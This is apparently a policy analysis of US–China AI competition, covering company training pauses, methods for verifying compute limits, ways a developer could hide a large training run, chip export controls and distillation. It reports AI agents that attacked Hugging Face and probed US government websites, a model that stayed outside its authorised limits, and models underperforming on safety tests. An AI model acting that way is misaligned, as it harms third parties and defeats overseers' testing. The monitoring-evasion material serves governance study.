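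Some officials doubt that a dangerous form of AI is coming. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, according to Transformer. A government that believes this has little reason to slow down, but also little reason to expect a decisive advantage from winning a race. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has repeatedly loosened controls on chip sales to China, and conclude that it hasn't consistently behaved like a government in a race.

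Judging by the record up to late November 2026, Trump's administration would probably not slow frontier development even if China did. The incident channel with China suggests that at least some officials take shared accidents seriously, but it barely slows US development, so a government that wanted to race would agree to it too.

### The pauses of 2026

American companies have been more willing to stop than their government has been to ask them to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week halt on one kind of training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and stopped using its riskier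 training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped training its newest models after agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026). The company said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Days later it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

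These pauses cost OpenAI money, and it didn't wait for another company, Chinese or American, to pause first. They are the best evidence that a competitor in the race sometimes thinks the danger outweighs the reward. Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg observes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that nobody can escape the race.

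The evidence has limits. Each pause followed an accident or a failed test, so the pauses show only that a company will stop when its own systems go wrong, which even a reckless company might do to avoid lawsuits. The early pauses lasted weeks, less than the American lead, which is measured in months. And in February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). A company that will be careful only if its rivals can't overtake it is playing something like the assurance game.

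### Whether the race is a story told by its runners

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes beyond the claim that China isn't racing towards AGI, arguing that the story of a race began largely as fiction and that many of the people who tell it benefit from it. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the race that does exist is mainly among companies based in the United States. The historian Niall Ferguson, by contrast, sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson (2026)).

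Transformer's account, based on research its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives examples of the motive. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a vast secret AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including in its case for looser copyright rules. In 2024 investors also cited China in opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests.

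Claims made by an interested party can still be right, and Chinese companies have come within months of the American frontier since some of these were made. Transformer's main funder also has close links to Anthropic, one of the companies that promote the race, but those links would, if anything, discourage the article's criticism.

The argument is most useful as a warning about beliefs. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race will start one, because each country reads the other's investment as a threat and responds in kind. In the game, this can happen if R is 5. A country that becomes convinced its rival is racing will then race too, even though it would have preferred mutual care and the technology has not changed. If R is 2, both countries would race with or without such talk.

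There are signs that rivalry makes it harder to argue for AI regulation in both countries. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan had made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke complain that companies in the United States use the fear of unsafe Chinese AI to argue against regulation.

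### Conduct that would show a preference for restraint

Both governments make statements about human control of AI, but a government that wanted to race could easily make them too. Conduct is better evidence of restraint when a government that wanted to race would have to give up too much to copy it.

The clearest sign that a government would rather both sides be careful would be a public, conditional offer. Washington could say that it will delay any training run above a stated size for as long as China does the same, and then keep its word. Beijing could offer to withhold the weights of any model that fails a test for dangerous cyber skills if American companies accept the same test. A government in a prisoner's dilemma might make such an offer for show, but it would break its promise once the other side complied. A government that refused a limit even when it could check the other side's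 compliance would show that it preferred to race.

Neither the United States nor China has restrained its own frontier AI companies while the other gained ground. A government that thought caution was always better would do so without needing the other to offer the same.

If China obtained plenty of advanced chips and still put most of them into applications, its present restraint would look like a choice. If a Chinese regulator blocked a leading open-weight release because of the model's cyber or biological skills, that would show that Beijing's idea of safety extends to dangers shared with the United States. Strong evidence of American restraint would be a law or order requiring pauses like OpenAI's, which the government enforced even after a Chinese model had narrowed the gap.

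Offers of mutual restraint in nuclear testing have both succeeded and failed. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others also refrained. Within two months Washington, Moscow and London had signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

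## Can compliance be checked?

The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions that other countries could detect from a distance. It still allowed underground tests, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell a small bomb from an earthquake. A limit on AI would face the same difficulty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification explains that each government would need to know where the other's chips are, what they are being used for and what the resulting models can do.

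Satellites can supply some of this, but the rest would take inspectors or new devices. The table runs roughly from the easiest thing to check to the hardest:

| What to check | Main methods | State of the methods in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power records | In use |
| Chip stocks | Sales records, a register of chips, factory inspections | Estimates from public records exist; an international register is a proposal |
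| Size of training runs | On-site inspectors, sensors, rerunning parts of a run | Inspectors could start now; sensors and reruns are prototypes |
| Safety testing | Outside testers, tests that keep the model secret | Routine for open-weight models; small pilots for closed ones |
| Use of a finished model | Devices that record or limit what chips run | Recording devices are prototypes; limiting devices are proposals |
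| Human control of weapons | Inspection of weapons and their software | No accepted method |

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help with every row.

### Finding data centres and counting chips

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites because it has to get rid of so much heat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a site needs cooling towers or large chillers that ordinary buildings of its size don't have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

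The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government may try to hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think it could hide one with 10,000 chips, and possibly one with 100,000.

Power records are less distinctive. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Foreign inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation.

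Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and the sites Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total.

New chips are easier to track, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them. A register could record each chip from the factory to its data centre, and inspectors could check random samples. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such a register. China would have to open its own chip factories to the same checks.

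### Hiding a run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer wants to do one anyway. Each of its chips delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical speed. Over 90 days, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 45 MW. A satellite would probably find a single site of that size, but the developer has other options:

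| How the developer trains the model | Sites | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once in one place | 1 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Split over five sites | 5 | 6,400 | 9 MW |
| Split over 32 sites | 32 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| After two years of better algorithms | 1 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Spread over 18 months | 1 | 5,300 | 7.5 MW |
| Better algorithms and five sites | 5 | 700 | 1 MW |

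Five sites are enough to bring each one below 10 MW. Splitting can slow training, since the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a project that has already trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists possible responses. Governments could lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for the data traffic between sites. Lowering the size threshold would bring inspectors into many more buildings, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

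The fourth row assumes that better methods keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds each year. After two years, the same model would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which the rule would allow. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would make violations harder to find.

Reinforcement learning makes it easier to spread training over time. A developer takes a finished model, has it attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to favour what worked. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which looks similar to serving customers. The developer can split this training into batches over months, each well below the limit. The rule would therefore have to count all the training a model has had, and inspectors would need to see its training history as well as the current run.

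### Checking what declared chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared computing happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale computing, and that no large hidden data centres exist. Because a cheat needs only one gap, Baker and colleagues propose six overlapping layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

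*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. One surprise visit a year would have about a 25% chance of falling within a 90-day run, and four visits on random dates would raise that chance to 68%. Even an inspector who arrived during the run would need records to know what the machines were doing.

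Inspectors can check those records by repeating some of the work. The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors pick intervals at random, rerun them on computers they trust and compare the results. Repeating 1% of the run in the example would take about 320 chips for 90 days. Rerunning intervals can confirm that the declared run took place, but it doesn't rule out a second, undeclared run on the same chips.

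Power sensors could help check compliance, because training and inference (running a finished model) draw current in different patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They then disguised training in four ways. Once they had prepared the software for such disguises, it detected three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. An extra check raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

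In November, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. However, an operator who tampered with the initial recording of permitted work could make the monitor miss training without any sign of failure. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 32,000 chips would raise about 3,600 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is weak evidence of the true rate.

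Both experiments used a single chip and models far smaller than frontier models, and neither included reinforcement learning. A meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated such a meter and found that it could detect training in which all the chips work in step, but that other equipment with a similar rhythm caused false alarms.

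Engineers are beginning to test larger systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware company's own pilot, which records network traffic on a rack of H200s and recomputes some of the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool, and the team publishes both its failures and its successes. Amodo's account gives no results for either project, and a rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips.

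Some AI chips already have a security feature called confidential computing, which lets a program process data without revealing it to the machine's owner. This feature could also certify what a chip has run. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

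Chips that block forbidden work remain a proposal. A chip might, for example, slow down unless it received regular permission to continue. Whoever gave the permission could cripple a rival's data centres by withholding it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Whistleblower programmes would be much simpler to set up. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance would be 18%. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a repressive government can frighten everyone at once. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Whistleblowing will become less effective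 if AI takes over so much of the research that few people know what a company is doing.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged which agreements states could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
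| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take several years, because companies would have to design them, manufacture the chips and replace much of the existing stock. They expect rules for data centres to become verifiable within a few years if serious effort goes into it.

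They assumed that developers could split training across sites with little loss and that algorithms would improve quickly, so their forecast already allows for the evasions in the example. But it depends on inspecting small data centres as well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide, and staffing inspections on that scale could be harder than building the devices.

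Baker and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, but their conclusion gives no number of years. They think whistleblower programmes could begin with little preparation. They also think cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. The two reports are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage contributed to both. Gabriel Kulp worked on the Baker report and the first sensor experiment, and both sensor experiments used a chip that Amodo hosted. People with no stake in showing that verification works need to test it. Governments also need to begin work on it, and neither the American nor the Chinese text of September 2026 mentions it.

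### Safety tests, finished models and weapons

Open-weight models are the easiest to test, and American and British agencies have tested Chinese ones without needing Beijing's permission. Chinese testers can reach closed American models only through the developers' services. A rule requiring safe models would therefore be easier to check for Chinese models than for American ones, but only after release, which may be too late.

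For a closed model, inspectors must also know that the company tested the same model it uses. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, UK AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to each other. But secure equipment cannot make up for a weak test. A developer can train a model to pass known questions, and a model may perform below its real ability on the test.

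The use of a finished model is harder to check, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues describe methods that apply to thousands of chips working for months, and acknowledge that smaller uses might also be dangerous. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors could compare the traffic with the operator's declarations. This monitoring can't cover an open-weight model running on someone's private machine.

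Human control of weapons is even harder to check, because weapons move and armies guard their software. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step after inspectors leave. Neither government has said how it would monitor the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*.

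### Nuclear and chemical inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, keeps accounts of nuclear material, visits sites, installs cameras, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. Many proposals for AI borrow from it. Its worst failure was missing hidden sites in Iraq, which ran a secret programme to enrich uranium before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

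AI chips resemble nuclear material in that inspectors can count them and few factories can make the best ones. But uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, while a computation leaves none unless somebody keeps a record. A chip can also switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds, and its owner can copy the resulting model to another country. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability also shrinks by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

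Chemical weapons are a closer comparison because many of their ingredients, like AI chips, have ordinary industrial uses. Under a convention that took effect in 1997, inspectors visit chemical plants as well as weapons sites, and they have confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. In September 2017, they confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stock. Six months later, someone used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia.

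The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member country, but no member used that right in the convention's first 25 years. Such a demand is a public accusation, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Routine visits to AI data centres on random dates would avoid that problem.

Rivals can also develop inspection methods together before they agree on a limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later, both countries ratified a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. The United States and China could try out a power sensor on a small model that neither minds revealing.

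### Whether inspection exposes secrets

An inspector who can tell that a company is training a model might also learn how it does so. Trained models and training methods are worth stealing, a list of data centres is useful to someone planning an attack, and armed forces may use the same data centres. Sensors add a further risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design and parameters of neural networks.

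This fear has precedents. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors. Washington rejected a draft inspection system for it in 2001, partly because inspections might expose military and commercial secrets.

Arms inspectors have, however, found ways to learn one fact without learning others. Under New START, a US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Harack and colleagues propose a digital version for AI:

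1. While a developer's chips work, a trusted device records a "commitment", a short string calculated from the data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them.
2. The developer later brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the string. A match confirms that the data are genuine.
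4. A test program checks the data against the rules and releases only the result.

The tests can also stay secret, which matters if they contain knowledge about biological weapons. Nobody has built such a neutral data centre, and the two governments would have to trust its hardware as well as its guards. Harack thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

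Secrecy is therefore a serious objection to detailed inspection of frontier models and military computing, at least until someone has built these systems and experts have tried to break them. It is a weaker objection to counting chips or declaring large data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments could also keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspections would reveal less about it.

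### Agreements that work without inspectors

A promise not to publish the weights of models with dangerous cyber skills would be easy to monitor, because publication is visible to everyone. Someone could leak the weights anonymously, but a company that openly released them couldn't deny it. Outside testers would still have to decide which models the promise covered.

The incident channel can also work without inspection. A government that conceals an accident risks the victim discovering it, and a warning that arrives is useful even if governments withhold others. Sharing safety procedures needs little checking, since each country can test the advice on its own systems. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons depends on neither leader wanting a machine to start a nuclear war.

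Governments could check compliance with even a limit on training mainly through satellites and intelligence if they set the limit high enough. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 320,000 chips and 450 MW, so a cheat would have to spread it over at least 45 sites to keep each one below 10 MW. The 10²⁴ ceiling in the MIRI draft is far harder to police from outside because a 90-day run of that size would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. Inspectors would have to find and monitor even small clusters.

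## Do chip controls help or block an agreement?

American export controls partly determine how many AI clusters inspectors would have to look for in China. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Supporters think the controls slow a rival and give Washington something to trade for promises on safety. Critics think they push China to build a domestic chip supply that outsiders can't count, and convince Beijing that safety talks are another way to hold it back.

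### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the rules. Anyone who wants to ship a listed chip or machine to China must ask the bureau for a licence, which it normally refuses for the best chips. The rules also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so the US government can restrict chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

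The first rules restricted chips based on their processing power and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections, such as the H800, to China. In October 2023 the bureau replaced the connection test with one based on "performance density", roughly the processing power per square millimetre of chip, which brought the H800 under the controls. The same revision extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

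| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and the machines that make them |
| October 2023 | New density test; more countries; Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that Washington never enforced |
| September 2025 | Controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, suspended soon afterwards |
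| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips remotely, and licences for five more countries |

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

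### The H200 sale that mostly failed

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also required applicants to list any remote users in China and several other countries.

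Washington approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Chinese customs then blocked most deliveries. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

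The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, enough for about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either the estimate is too high, or the stock in Hong Kong includes chips that Nvidia sold earlier or had not yet counted as sold. If the estimate is right, Beijing was turning away more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

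On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts this.

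First, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to a "significant volume" of computing power. A data centre that already owns the chips also needs a licence if it later starts providing such access. Those already providing it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Second, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if they meet reporting rules.

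The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's maximum operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives the equivalent as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, each of which has more than twice the processing performance.

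With 750 H100s working at 40% of their theoretical speed, a company could match the computation behind DeepSeek's R1 in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The threshold allows research and small models but makes frontier training impractical, provided that companies cannot combine several small rentals. Data centres that share a workload count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But each operator sees only its own part of a job, and a customer could use intermediaries to hide its identity. The rule also exempts systems that recommend videos or products, although their chips could train a language model.

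The rule may face a legal challenge. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. The House passed that bill in January, but it had not become law.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, was therefore also behind the newest chip controls. They took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

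### The bills in Congress

The rule did not satisfy Congress. Three stalled chip bills gained support in November after allegations about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents out chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put all three into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

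The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

The MATCH Act, the most disputed of the three, covers chipmaking machines. It mainly targets lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates this market and already cannot sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The act would extend the ban to most of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The United States would first have 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, to persuade its allies to adopt matching controls, and would then impose its own on their companies, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking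 Tools*. An earlier version would also have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the December version allows this with American permission.

The Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that his government was trying to stop the act. ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China.

### What China has done in return

In December 2024, the day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three materials have military and electronic uses. China responded much more strongly in 2025. A month after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Both governments then suspended their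 measures under the trade truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts.

That exchange showed that China could put enough pressure on Washington to make it suspend one of its controls. China's commerce ministry also threatened unspecified countermeasures after the November 2026 rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told CNA that the MATCH Act would probably be "a pretty big red line".

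Beijing blocked the H200 chips partly to make Chinese companies buy domestic processors. It is also building up its chipmaking equipment manufacturers, whose share of the Chinese market has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

### How many chips China can get

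Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is about 1% of the 20.2 million advanced chips that Epoch AI has since counted worldwide. Kessler was defending the controls, but problems in Chinese factories also point to low output. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend processors. Industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC would need twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

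China has prepared for tighter controls by stockpiling chipmaking machines. By one estimate, it has at least 340 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Most make ordinary chips for cars and electronics, but some could switch to making AI processors. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with these machines, so it is easier for them to make more chips than better ones.

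Smuggling adds a supply of similar size, though the amount is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men with fraud over the final destination of AI servers, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

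Renting may have been more important than either. Megaspeed alone bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years for its data centres in Malaysia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). It denies sending chips to China, but under the old rules it did not need to, because a customer in Shanghai could use them over the internet. The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Only part of that loss would come from Chinese demand, since the rule also covers other buyers in the five countries. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting to buy its chips.

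### What the controls have done to Chinese models

Chinese developers say the shortage of advanced chips hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on these chips, not money. Yet Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, even as Washington tightened the controls.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 is weaker evidence against the chip controls than it first appeared. The company reported training R1's base model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until Washington closed that loophole in October 2023. R1 therefore showed what a skilled team could do with chips that the earlier rules allowed.

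Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. American companies might still lead because they have more money and customers. If China had been able to buy chips freely, it would probably have a much larger share of the world's computing power than the roughly 10% it has acquired since 2022. The controls have probably limited the number of models China can train and the number of people it can serve more than the quality of its best model. That helps those who want to slow China down somewhat, but one dangerous model is enough for a developer to cause a disaster.

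### Copying models through their answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is one way to make up for missing chips. A developer benefits from the stronger model's expensive training for the price of querying that model, without importing any chips.

American companies say that Chinese companies distill their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Its accusation against Alibaba in September involved 151 million exchanges.

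DeepSeek denied the claim about R1 when it published the model's methods in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, saying R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some copying could have happened indirectly. This is plausible because such text is common online. For the same reason, a Chinese model could sound like ChatGPT, or even call itself ChatGPT, without its developer having deliberately copied OpenAI's models.

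Account records are better evidence, but only the accusing companies hold them. They show that someone asked a great many questions, but not how much a particular model gained from the answers. DeepSeek's own work suggests that the gain can be large. The company used about 800,000 examples, generated mainly with R1, to teach much smaller models to reason, with good results. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would be almost 190 times as many, though an ordinary customer's exchanges may be far less useful for training than selected examples.

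Distillation weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone, since a company with few chips can still train its model on the outputs of a model built with many. Distillation is also a poor subject for an early agreement, because the two sides dispute the facts and American companies can act without Beijing by verifying customers' identities and blocking suspicious accounts.

### Whether controls give Washington leverage

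A restriction is useful in bargaining only if the other side wants it lifted and believes that it can be. Restrictions on the H200 offer little leverage because Beijing mostly refused the chip when Washington offered it. Restrictions on chipmaking tools look more useful. China cannot yet replace ASML's machines, it bought them heavily before the controls could tighten, and analysts expect it to retaliate over the MATCH Act.

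Trump has also weakened the second condition. He told Fox News that the United States might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Beijing has little reason to make safety commitments in exchange for chips it may get by waiting.

The bills in Congress would make waiting less attractive, but a ban set by law is harder to trade away than one set by officials. During the AI Overwatch Act's 18-month ban, Trump would be unable to offer Blackwells in return for anything unless the law allowed exceptions. The revised MATCH Act would leave more room to bargain, because officials could grant or refuse permission to service machines as relations changed.

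### Whether controls make chips easier to count

Supporters also argue that controls help verification. As long as China depends on foreign chips, records from a few companies show roughly how much computing power it has. If China makes its own chips, foreigners will have to estimate its computing power from satellite images and factory equipment, or persuade Beijing to let inspectors in.

Licensed sales make chips easier to count than a ban does. The H200 rule required tests of the chips and a list of remote users, and a Chinese company that buys openly has an invoice, while smuggled chips leave no reliable record. ASML's maintenance staff also know where the company's machines are and how heavily factories use them. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times warns that if ASML had to leave, a Chinese rival could hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn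 from them. The permission system in the revised act could prevent this, but only if officials grant permission.

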